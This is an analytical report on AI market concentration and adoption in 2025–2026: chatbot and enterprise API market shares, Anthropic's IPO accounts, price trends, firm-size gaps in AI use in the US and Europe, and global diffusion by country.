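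New models seem to attract users temporarily. Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, and the next month OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to concentrate on core products. Gemini's share of downloads among the six main AI apps reached 34 percent that quarter but fell to 22 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Gemini 3 can explain only the later part of Gemini's rise, because its share of website visits had already grown from 7.6 percent in May to 14 percent in October. Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* reports that Gemini's visits doubled between August and November, while ChatGPT's rose about 1 percent. Claude's visits rose 24 percent in October 2026, after Anthropic released three models in about two weeks.

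The effects of advertising and politics on Claude's growth are hard to separate. In February 2026, Anthropic used Super Bowl commercials to promote Claude as a chatbot without advertisements, just as OpenAI began showing them to ChatGPT's free users. Weeks later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon. Fortune reported that Claude took first place in Apple's American App Store, pushing ChatGPT to second. According to Huang, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at about three times the usual rate in the second week of March. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, but it kept most of its gains. Visits to its website more than doubled between February and March and had not fallen back by October.

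Few people seem to use several chatbots. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the app-tracking company Apptopia found early in 2026 that one in five AI users had more than one app. By July, 86 percent used just one chatbot, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). People who add a second one may barely change their habits, since Americans who downloaded Claude in early 2026 used ChatGPT only about 5 percent less the following month. This helps explain how Claude could gain millions of users while ChatGPT's total also rose. It also limits how much ChatGPT is weakened when a rival gains users, at least until those users move more of their questions to the rival.

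### Comparison with search

Google still handles about 90 percent of the world's search queries, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA*. That share alone gives search an HHI of at least 8,100, which is higher than the chatbot market's HHI on any of the counts above. Google has also kept its lead for many years, whereas ChatGPT's share of website visits fell by more than 20 points in one year.

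Chatbots have not replaced search. Similarweb found that 95 percent of ChatGPT users also use Google, according to The Next Web. Google now answers many searches with an AI-written summary above the links, called an AI Overview. According to Comscore, these appeared in 39.4 percent of desktop Google searches in June 2026, up from 25.8 percent eleven months earlier. People who read these summaries are using Google's AI, but none of the chatbot counts includes them. Adding them would raise Google's share of consumer AI use, possibly by a great deal.

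## Who sells AI to businesses, and who earns the revenue?

Businesses buy most of their AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but surveys disagree about which of the three sells the most. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, ranks Anthropic first, while Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, ranks OpenAI first. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public, so outsiders can now check some of these estimates against actual revenue.

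### Two surveys with different leaders

For Menlo's annual report on AI in business, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 American decision-makers at companies that already used AI. They estimated shares of spending on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a firm's own software send requests to a model. In an earlier survey, Menlo Ventures (2025) asked roughly 150 technical managers about usage instead of spending.

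| Developer | 2023 (%) | Mid-2025, usage (%) | Late 2025, spending (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 | 25 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 32 | 40 |
| Google | 7 | 20 | 21 |
| All others | 31 | 23 | 12 |

Menlo's usage and spending figures differ less than their labels suggest. In both surveys, respondents reported what share of their AI work ran on each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company or application. For the spending figures, it also compared the results with published financial data, but it did not add up invoices. If two models do equal amounts of work and one costs five times as much, spending splits 83 to 17, but workload shares alone would show an even split. Both reports put OpenAI's 2023 share at 50 percent, although one labels its series usage and the other spending.

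Anthropic's accounts suggest that the spending estimate was too high. Tully and colleagues put business spending on model APIs at $12.5 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's estimated 40 percent share of that would be $5 billion. Anthropic's total revenue that year was $4.59 billion, including subscriptions, which the API figure leaves out. The estimate may reflect the pace of spending late in the year, when Anthropic's sales were much higher than in January. Otherwise, either the market or Anthropic's share of it was smaller than Menlo thought.

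On Menlo's figures, OpenAI lost nearly half its share between 2023 and 2025, but the market did not become less concentrated. The combined share of the three named companies rose from 69 to 88 percent, and the sum of their squared shares, a measure of concentration, rose from 2,693 to 2,770.

Andreessen Horowitz published a contrary result less than two months after Menlo's. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed firms. OpenAI received about 56 percent of these companies' spending on models. About 78 percent of the companies used OpenAI's models in production, compared with 44 percent for Anthropic's. Wang and colleagues also cite the data firm Yipit's panel of about 1,000 medium and large companies, in which about 85 percent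 used OpenAI and 55 percent used Anthropic.

The market can't have changed that much in two months, so the difference probably comes from whom the two firms asked. Wang and colleagues left out coding-tool start-ups, which buy enormous numbers of tokens, often from Anthropic, while Menlo's weights include start-ups' applications. Menlo surveyed only Americans, while more than 80 percent of the companies in the other survey were multinationals. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample was not random and may include too many companies that are advanced in AI.

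Both firms disclose their investments, but the choice of sample can favour a company they have invested in even if nobody alters an answer. The results are compatible if OpenAI had more large corporate customers and Anthropic had more customers that use models heavily.

The surveys also disagree about applications. Tully and colleagues estimate that businesses spent $19 billion on them in 2025 and that start-ups had 63 percent of the market, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft led among large companies in both chat assistants and coding tools, and that 65 percent of companies preferred an established supplier when one offered a suitable product.

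### What OpenRouter measures

Akimitsu's HHI of about 1,150 for model use is based on one day's traffic, 20 July 2026, on the developer platform OpenRouter. The largest provider had 19 percent of that traffic, and no other reached 16 percent. Chinese developers had about 66 percent and American developers 33 percent.

These are shares of tokens, so a token from a cheap model counts as much as one from an expensive model. If the Chinese models cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens and the American ones $5, the American developers would earn about 83 percent of the revenue from a third of the tokens.

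OpenRouter's data also exclude customers who buy directly from a developer or through their usual cloud provider, as most large firms do. Tully and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for only 1 percent of business API use in late 2025. Chinese models improved in the following months, but a rise from 1 to 66 percent among the same customers is very unlikely. OpenRouter's data are better evidence of what independent developers choose when switching is easy than of what businesses in general buy.

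### Has the market become less concentrated?

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the HHI for paid access to language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months.

At 2,086, the 2026 market is still highly concentrated under the current threshold of 1,800. Du calls it moderately concentrated because the paper uses the 2010 threshold of 2,500, and concludes that competition authorities have less reason to hurry. The index's decline has also slowed, from 1,343 points in the first year to 925 in the second and 204 in the third. If it kept falling by 204 points a year, it would reach 1,800 around the middle of 2027.

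The level of the index is uncertain too. Du had no data on how much customers bought, so the market shares are proxies, and the paper doesn't explain how it constructed them. Du's 13 percent share for DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with the 1 percent of business usage that Menlo Ventures found in mid-2025. A proxy that gives weight to cheap or popular models would produce a lower index than one based on spending. Du's finding that OpenAI lost its early dominance agrees with every other source, but Menlo's shares don't support the conclusion that concentration fell by half.

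### What Anthropic's accounts show

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed a prospectus, which companies must do before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November with third-quarter results. The table's figures come from the two filings, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and *Anthropic revised S-1*. The first-quarter figure is the first-half figure minus the second-quarter figure.

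| Period | Anthropic's revenue ($bn) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | Full year |
| 2024 | 0.39 | Full year |
| 2025 | 4.59 | Full year |
| January to March 2026 | 4.73 | Unaudited |
| April to June 2026 | 11.56 | Unaudited |
| July to September 2026 | 16.96 | Unaudited |

US rules require an audit of the annual statements in a prospectus but not of the quarterly ones. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was higher than in all of 2025. Growth then slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

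The accounts also provide a check on the run rates reported in the press. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gave a run rate of $47 billion for late May. Second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $46 billion, so the run rate fairly described sales at the time. The $9 billion run rate for the end of 2025, however, was about twice the revenue Anthropic booked that year.

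No filed accounts from OpenAI were available for comparison, and most public figures for its revenue are unaudited run rates, which can't fairly be added to Anthropic's booked revenue. By rough estimates from Menlo's surveys, the two companies together received 62 percent of business spending on model APIs in 2023 and 67 percent in 2025.

Developers can also record the same sale differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, a developer that reports gross revenue records $100 and one that reports net revenue records $80. Futurum Group argued in June that Anthropic's gross reporting made its sales look larger than those of developers that report net.

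Businesses supply roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. The research firm Sacra reports that these customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the large customers included more than half of the Fortune 500.

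Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and no single customer accounted for more than 10 percent. Sacra puts the top five at 21 percent in the third quarter. Together these figures imply about 29 percent in the first half, so its dependence on a few customers seems to be falling.

Much of the money then passes to companies that supply computing. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of the year. That implies a total of nearly $19 billion, or 57 percent of revenue.

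### Falling prices

Developers charge for API use by the token, usually with separate prices for the text a customer sends and the text the model produces. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020. In February 2025, Google charged $0.10 per million, 1/600 as much, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model.

Du uses 62 price records to estimate how quickly prices fell in three tiers of models. Du assumes that prices fall by a constant proportion each year and measures the speed as a half-life, the time a price takes to halve. The half-life was 1.1 years for the cheapest tier and about 1.5 years for the middle tier. It was 3.6 years for the most expensive tier, but the fitted curve explained only 3 percent of the variation in those prices, so they had no clear trend.

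Part of this contrast follows from how Du defined the tiers. A model belongs to the top tier only if its input price is above $5 per million tokens. When a developer replaces a $30 model with an equally good one at $2, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 in 2025, the new model falls outside the top tier and does not lower its average price. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen much faster than the top tier's half-life suggests, but someone who always uses the newest and strongest model has seen a much smaller reduction.

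A monopolist whose costs fall will usually cut prices too, so lower prices do not prove competition. Du attributes nearly all of the fall in costs to better software and model design. The timing of some price cuts is better evidence of competition. DeepSeek offered a model at $0.14 per million input tokens in May 2024, and OpenAI introduced GPT-4o mini at $0.15 two months later. In early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 cost $0.55, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du infers that OpenAI's price reflected market power instead of cost, though DeepSeek may have had a cheaper design or accepted a thin margin. DeepSeek's entry put pressure on prices, but OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, still cost $10 at launch.

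Businesses have mostly spent the savings on more and better AI. Menlo Ventures found that customers switched to new models instead of using old ones at lower prices. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45 percent of Anthropic's users were on Claude Sonnet 4, and the share on Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83 to 16 percent. In Wang and colleagues' survey, average spending on models rose from about $4.5 million to $7 million per company over two years.

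### Switching and lock-in

Only 11 percent of respondents in Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey had changed supplier in the previous year. Another 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23 percent had not changed models. OpenAI's share had halved in less than two years despite this apparently strong loyalty.

Both can be true in a market that grows this fast, because a developer can keep nearly all its customers while most of the growth goes to its rivals. If a firm spends $10 on OpenAI's models one year, and the next year spends $10 on OpenAI's and $30 on Anthropic's, it has not switched, but OpenAI's share of its spending has fallen from 100 to 25 percent. Many firms buy from several suppliers. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 81 percent used three or more families of models in testing or production, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier.

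Anthropic's third quarter may be an example of customers moving their spending. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) argues that Anthropic's growth slowed partly because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's improved, and also mentions claims that AI use dips in summer. Revenue still rose 47 percent, so at most customers gave Anthropic a smaller share of their new spending.

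Coding tools could make it harder for rivals to win customers away. Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic had 54 percent of the market for models used in coding in late 2025, up from 42 percent six months before, while OpenAI had 21 percent. Those two shares alone give an HHI of more than 3,300. Anthropic sells both the model and a coding agent, Claude Code, and a team that builds its working methods around Claude Code would have to change them to switch. More than half of Anthropic's large customers used both its API platform and at least one of its applications in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 30 percent at the end of 2025.

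The start-up Cursor, however, took significant share from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, even though Copilot was the first widely used coding assistant and had the advantage of GitHub's existing customers. Cursor let programmers choose among models from different companies, so they could change models without changing tools. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that GitHub Copilot remained the leader among large companies and that the cost of switching models was rising. Firms had built working systems around older OpenAI models and saw little reason to rebuild them.

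These habits seem to tie customers to Anthropic more than long contracts do. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and Morningstar's analyst called that revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". By September 2026, customers who were already buying a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold, but Anthropic told investors that large customers could reduce or stop their spending.

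Anthropic has made much firmer promises to its own suppliers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports commitments of about $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace.

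## Are small firms keeping up with large ones?

About one in four American employers used AI in early October 2026, up from about one in six in early November 2025. Large firms still use it much more than small ones in both the United States and Europe. Small firms' use is growing proportionally faster, but large firms' use is rising by more percentage points each year, so whether small firms are catching up depends on the measure.

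### The American survey

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they have recently used AI. Its sample includes only businesses with employees. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that each two-week round goes to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in the sample, so a business answers at most once every twelve weeks.

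In September 2023, 3.7 percent of firms said they had used AI in producing goods or services. The think tank EIG puts the share at 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 and 10 percent in September 2025. Poleg fitted a trend to these answers and found that growth sped up from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Poleg estimated that date from the data, so it is approximate.

In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question to ask about AI in any business function. The old wording had confused people. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, from the corporate card company Ramp, points out that a software firm doesn't obviously produce "goods", and that the old question missed AI in finance, sales and customer service. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the measured rate immediately rose from about 10 to 17 percent,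 without a surge in actual use.

Comparing 3.7 percent in 2023 with the latest figure would therefore exaggerate the growth. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 17.3 percent for the first survey with the new wording and 24.6 percent for 21 September to 4 October 2026. If 1.7 times as many firms had always said yes to the new question as to the old one, about 6.4 percent would have said yes to it in September 2023, and use would have grown almost fourfold instead of nearly sevenfold. The ratio may not hold for earlier years, because office use of chatbots probably spread faster than the use of AI in production.

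AI use rises with firm size in Willison's averages of the last six surveys, up to the release of 22 October. It was 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5 percent among those with 100 to 249, 27.9 percent among those with 50 to 99 and 23.8 percent among those with 20 to 49. Under the survey question's old wording, every size class was between 3 and 5 percent in late 2023 and between 7 and 13 percent in September 2025. The new question probably widened the measured gap, because a large firm has more departments in which someone might use AI.

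The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Smaller firms' use must have risen since then, because roughly nine in ten American employers have fewer than 20 employees and the overall rate rose from 19.8 percent in early May to 24.6 percent in early October. If that increase had come only from firms with 20 or more employees, their rate would have had to rise by more than 40 percentage points, but the rate among firms with at least 250 employees rose by only about four.

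Counting firms also understates how much of the economy uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms employed 32 percent of all workers. In information, professional services and finance, between 50 and 60 percent of very large firms used it.

### Ratio and gap in Europe

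Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, compiles a yearly survey of businesses with at least ten employees, covering their use of specific AI technologies such as speech recognition and text analysis. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports that 7.7 percent of these businesses used AI in 2021, 8.1 percent in 2023, 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. Large firms started far ahead, at 28 percent in 2021, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024).

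The table compares small firms (10 to 49 employees), medium ones (50 to 249) and large ones (250 or more). The Eurostat figures are as republished by TechRound for 2023 and by Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) for 2024. The Irish figures come from the CSO, Ireland's statistics office. The German figures are 2026 rates and changes since 2025. They come from *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release by Destatis, Germany's national statistics office.

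| Place and year | Small (%) | Medium (%) | Large (%) | Large divided by small | Large minus small (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2023 | 6.4 | 13 | 30.4 | 4.8 | 24 |
| EU, 2024 | 11 | 21 | 41 | 3.7 | 30 |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2 | 28.6 | 57.7 | 3.4 | 40.5 |
| Germany, 2025 | 23 | 36 | 57 | 2.5 | 34 |
| Germany, 2026 | 33 | 49 | 73 | 2.2 | 40 |

In both the EU and Germany, the ratio of large firms' AI adoption rate to small firms' fell, while the gap in percentage points widened. Small German firms' rate rose 10 points from a base of 23 percent, an increase of 43 percent. Large firms' rate rose 16 points from a base of 57 percent, an increase of 28 percent. The same figures can therefore be cited as evidence that AI is spreading, using the ratio, or that large firms are pulling away, using the gap.

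Two other calculations support the second reading. In 2025, 43 percent of large German firms did not use AI, and the 16-point rise means that more than a third of them started within a year. Among small firms, 77 percent did not use it, and about one in eight of them started. In 2026, 49 percent of medium firms used AI, close to the 48 percent of large firms that used it in 2024 (Nemitz, 2024, *20% of German companies will be using AI technologies in 2024*). Small firms were still well below that level, so they were more than two years behind large firms.

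A percentage-point gap like this usually narrows once few large firms are left to adopt, but it doesn't always close. Large companies have for decades used software that plans orders, stock and accounts, but The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* reports that 89 percent of large EU firms and only 41 percent of small ones had it in 2025. The ratio is 2.2, the same as for AI in Germany a year later. For business-intelligence software, which analyses a company's data, the rates were 69 and 11 percent. Large gaps between large and small firms are therefore common in business software, and the gap for AI is not unusually wide.

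Eurostat's survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but they may not be much further behind. The German state bank KfW's *Small and medium-sized enterprises are increasingly using artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 19 percent of businesses with fewer than five employees had used AI at some time between 2022 and 2024, compared with 36 percent of those with more than 50.

### Why private surveys find more users

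Private surveys report much higher rates. McKinsey's 2025 survey of companies worldwide, cited in MyBusinessFuture's *Business Trends 2026*, put adoption at 88 percent. The Chamber of Commerce found that 66 percent of U.S. small businesses used AI in 2026, up from 23 percent in 2023, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). A Goldman Sachs survey put the rate at 86 percent, more than three times the Census Bureau's rate for all employers.

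Much of the difference comes from who was surveyed. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had completed its training programme for small-business owners. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) says the results reflect only those businesses. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener than average to try new tools. McKinsey's respondents include many people at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, which are a tiny fraction of all firms.

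Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), a release from Germany's digital industry association, reports that 57 percent of German firms used AI in September 2026, against the official 37 percent. Firm size can't explain the whole gap. An earlier Bitkom survey, *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026), counted only firms with at least 20 employees. Even if the September survey did the same, most of its firms would have been small or medium-sized, and the official rate for medium firms was only 49 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the question asked, the timing or which firms chose to reply.

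Survey questions can be broader than headlines suggest. The European Commission's pollsters found in October 2026 that 42 percent of small and mid-sized firms used AI or "algorithmic management", which includes software that schedules staff without any AI. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports that most users described their use as limited and experimental. Some surveys, such as the Census Bureau's, ask about use in the past two weeks, while others ask about any use at all.

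Estimates of AI use also depend on who answers the survey. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives regularly used it themselves, so they may notice uses that an employee filling in a government form would not. Both executives and employees filling in forms may not know when other staff use chatbots on their own initiative, which is why the German research institute IAB (2026) regards the result of its workplace survey as closer to a lower limit.

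The official American figure has its own weakness because only about 10 percent of surveyed firms respond, according to a presentation published by the National Academies. If AI users were twice as likely to respond as other firms, a measured usage rate of 24.6 percent would mean a true rate of 14 percent. Statisticians can adjust for industry and size, but not for interest in AI. This bias is probably smaller than in a survey about AI, since most of the questions are about general business conditions.

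### Free tools and agents

Firms that report using AI may use it very differently. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of American firms using AI had it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the survey. In Germany, Zimmermann (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand*, found that 14 percent of small and medium-sized firms generated text or speech with AI, but only 3 percent used it for data analytics. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) report that most German workplaces with generative AI relied on free tools, although about half had spent some money on it.

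Among small-business owners surveyed by Goldman Sachs who used AI, 63 percent used it every day and 73 percent paid nothing or less than $100 a month for it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Only 18 percent said they had fully integrated it into their core operations.

Small firms may not spend far less on AI per employee than large ones. A business with ten employees that pays $100 a month spends $120 per employee a year. The multinationals in the Andreessen Horowitz survey spent about $7 million on models on average, which would be $140 per employee for a company of 50,000. The comparison is rough, because the large-firm figure covers only models and most of the small businesses paid less than $100 a month.

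Large firms have a clearer lead in agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials, up from 27 percent a year earlier. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 18 percent of the small businesses that used AI used agents at all, about 15 percent of everyone surveyed. The real gap is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the Goldman Sachs survey counted any use of agents and its sample was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

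### Profits, sales and jobs

The spread of AI agents has not yet increased the share of companies reporting that AI affects their profits. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of respondents reported some effect on earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier. That figure covers companies of all sizes, so the share among the largest could be higher.

Small firms that use AI a lot are more likely to report revenue growth. In a survey by the payments publication PYMNTS, 68 percent of frequent users said their revenue had grown in 2025, compared with 43 percent of occasional users and 37 percent of firms that rarely or never used AI. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* notes that this does not show that AI caused the growth. A growing firm has more money to spend on tools and more work to give them, and an ambitious owner may both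 expand the business and try AI.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) tries to remove such differences with a fixed-effects regression, which takes out whatever stays constant over time, such as one country being richer than another. Higher AI use was still associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. But the method cannot remove the effects of other causes that change at the same time as AI use. If an industry buys new machines, trains its staff and adopts AI in the same year, the regression may attribute the gains from all three to AI.

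In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their own firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent and productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. These are also opinions, but the executives had little reason to hide a large gain.

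Effects this small would barely change market shares. If large firms make half of all sales and get all of a 0.8 percent rise in output, their share would rise from 50 to 50.4 percent, a change that ordinary swings in demand could easily hide. So the evidence doesn't show that AI had shifted sales from small firms to large ones by early 2026, but it can't rule out shifts in particular industries.

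Survey answers about jobs are even harder to reconcile. The Chamber of Commerce reports that 47 percent of small businesses say AI is creating jobs. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 5 percent of owners using AI had added positions because of it, 6 percent had cut some, and 84 percent reported no change. The two surveys almost certainly measured different things. In the PYMNTS survey, 26 percent of firms had skipped a hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off in response to AI. Skipped hires were roughly four times as common as layoffs, so a count of layoffs would miss most of these cuts.

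### New and one-person businesses

Young firms use AI more than old ones, according to Yotzov and colleagues' study of four countries and Friedrich and Kagerl's study of German workplaces. A new company can choose its tools without replacing old systems, which may offset part of the disadvantage of being small.

A high number of new firms since ChatGPT's release is not evidence that AI leads people to start businesses. Applications to start businesses in the United States had already jumped in 2020, more than two years earlier, so the high number could have other causes. Better evidence would come from comparing industries where AI can do much of the work, such as design or software, with those where it can do little, before and after 2022. If AI were the cause, new firms should have increased more in the first group.

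The Census Bureau's AI figures also leave out self-employed people with no employees, because the survey covers only employers. AI might most easily replace a first hire in these businesses. Six in ten AI users in the PYMNTS survey said they produced more work without adding staff. If AI lets a firm stay at four employees when it would otherwise have grown to twelve, it will remain among the smallest firms in statistics grouped by headcount, even as its sales rise.

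AI can also take customers away from small firms. Frequent users in the PYMNTS survey estimated that AI saved them the equivalent of 16 percent of revenue in outside help, but that they lost 7 percent of revenue because customers used AI instead of their services. Much of that outside help probably comes from other small businesses, such as bookkeepers and marketing agencies. It is therefore unclear from these estimates whether small firms gained as a group, because some of the savings may be sales that other small firms lost.

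## Which people use AI, by income, education, occupation and country?

Microsoft estimates that about 29 percent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16 percent in poorer ones. The gap had widened by almost three percentage points in about a year. By 2025, the number of women using ChatGPT had caught up with the number of men, but Americans with a degree were still far more likely to have tried it than those without one. People differ much more in how much they use AI than in whether they use it at all.

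### Counting users

OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. Microsoft's estimate for all generative AI products is lower, even though it covers a whole quarter. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that 18.8 percent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used such a product in the second quarter. That is about one billion of the roughly 5.3 billion people of that age. ChatGPT's count includes people under 15 and over 64, and it may count someone with two accounts twice. Microsoft's count leaves out some newer AI services, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

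Estimates of AI use come from surveys, web traffic or company logs. In a 2025 Eurostat survey, just under 33 percent of Europeans aged 16 to 74 said they had used generative AI in the past three months. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses Similarweb's traffic estimates in *How people are using GenAI chatbots* to calculate the share of the population that visited the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini website in a month. The average across 37 countries was 27 percent in late 2025.

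The Eurostat and OECD figures differ partly because they cover different periods. Someone who asks a chatbot one question in three months counts as one user in Eurostat's survey but as a third of a user in the OECD's monthly average. The OECD also misses people who use only the phone apps, and Eurostat's respondents may count the AI summaries in Google's search results as AI use.

Microsoft estimates AI use from telemetry, the anonymised usage records that its software sends back. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) combines the share of computer users who use AI with the share of people who have a computer, then scales the result up by each country's ratio of mobile to desktop use. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people have a computer and 60 of them use AI. If two more people use AI only on a phone for each one who uses it on a computer, the total is 180, or 18 percent. If the true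 number is three, the total is 24 percent. An error in the ratio therefore matters most where few people own computers, mainly in poor countries.

It is also unclear how much someone must use AI for Microsoft to count them as a user. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026) describes a threshold of 90 minutes a month, which would exclude many casual users. Microsoft's own summaries mention only that the person used an AI product during the period.

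The OECD's country estimates have a correlation of 0.78 with Microsoft's and 0.63 with Eurostat's, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The sources broadly agree on which countries use AI more. But neither the OECD nor Microsoft observes phone app use directly, so both could be wrong about the same countries.

### Rich and poor countries

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North and a Global South. The 2025 figures in the table come from Microsoft (2026), and those for the first quarter of 2026 come from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Infobae reports the second-quarter figures.

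| Period | North (%) | South (%) | North minus South (points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft reported that AI adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South in the second half of 2025. That is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but proportional growth was almost equal, at 7.9 and 7.6 percent. Small German firms were gaining on large ones in proportional terms, but the South has not gained on the North. At its recent pace of about three points a year, the South would reach the North's early 2025 level around the middle of 2028.

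A higher estimate of AI use in China could narrow the gap between North and South. The world average of 18.8 percent implies that the North contains about 21 percent of working-age people, or 1.1 billion. That is too few to include China alongside the United States and Europe, so Microsoft must count China in the South, where it would make up nearly a quarter of the working-age population. ETN reports that Microsoft will soon cover more AI services and expects this to raise China's rate in particular. If that rate rose by ten points, the South's average would rise by more than two, and the gap would shrink to about ten points. Past gaps would shrink too if Microsoft revised the older figures in the same way, so a sudden narrowing in the next report wouldn't mean that poorer countries had started to catch up.

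The gap seems to come more from a lack of access than from a lack of interest. Microsoft attributes it to limited electricity and internet service and a shortage of digital skills, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. If half of the South's working-age people lacked them, the 16.2 percent who used AI would be 32 percent of those who had them, a higher rate than the North's.

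AI use doesn't rise neatly with national income. The United Arab Emirates led in the second quarter with 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 percent, and Ireland, France and Norway each had nearly 50 percent. The United States leads the world in building models but ranked 21st in use, with 33 percent, just behind Hungary. Jordan ranked 28th, two places above Finland, where income per person is roughly ten times as high at market exchange rates. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Microsoft explains the American rank by saying that a tool is harder to spread through a very large workforce than in a small, digitally centralised state.

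Microsoft cautions that a country's high rank for AI use is weak evidence of economic benefit, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). A country where many people ask AI for recipes can outrank one where fewer people use it to run factories.

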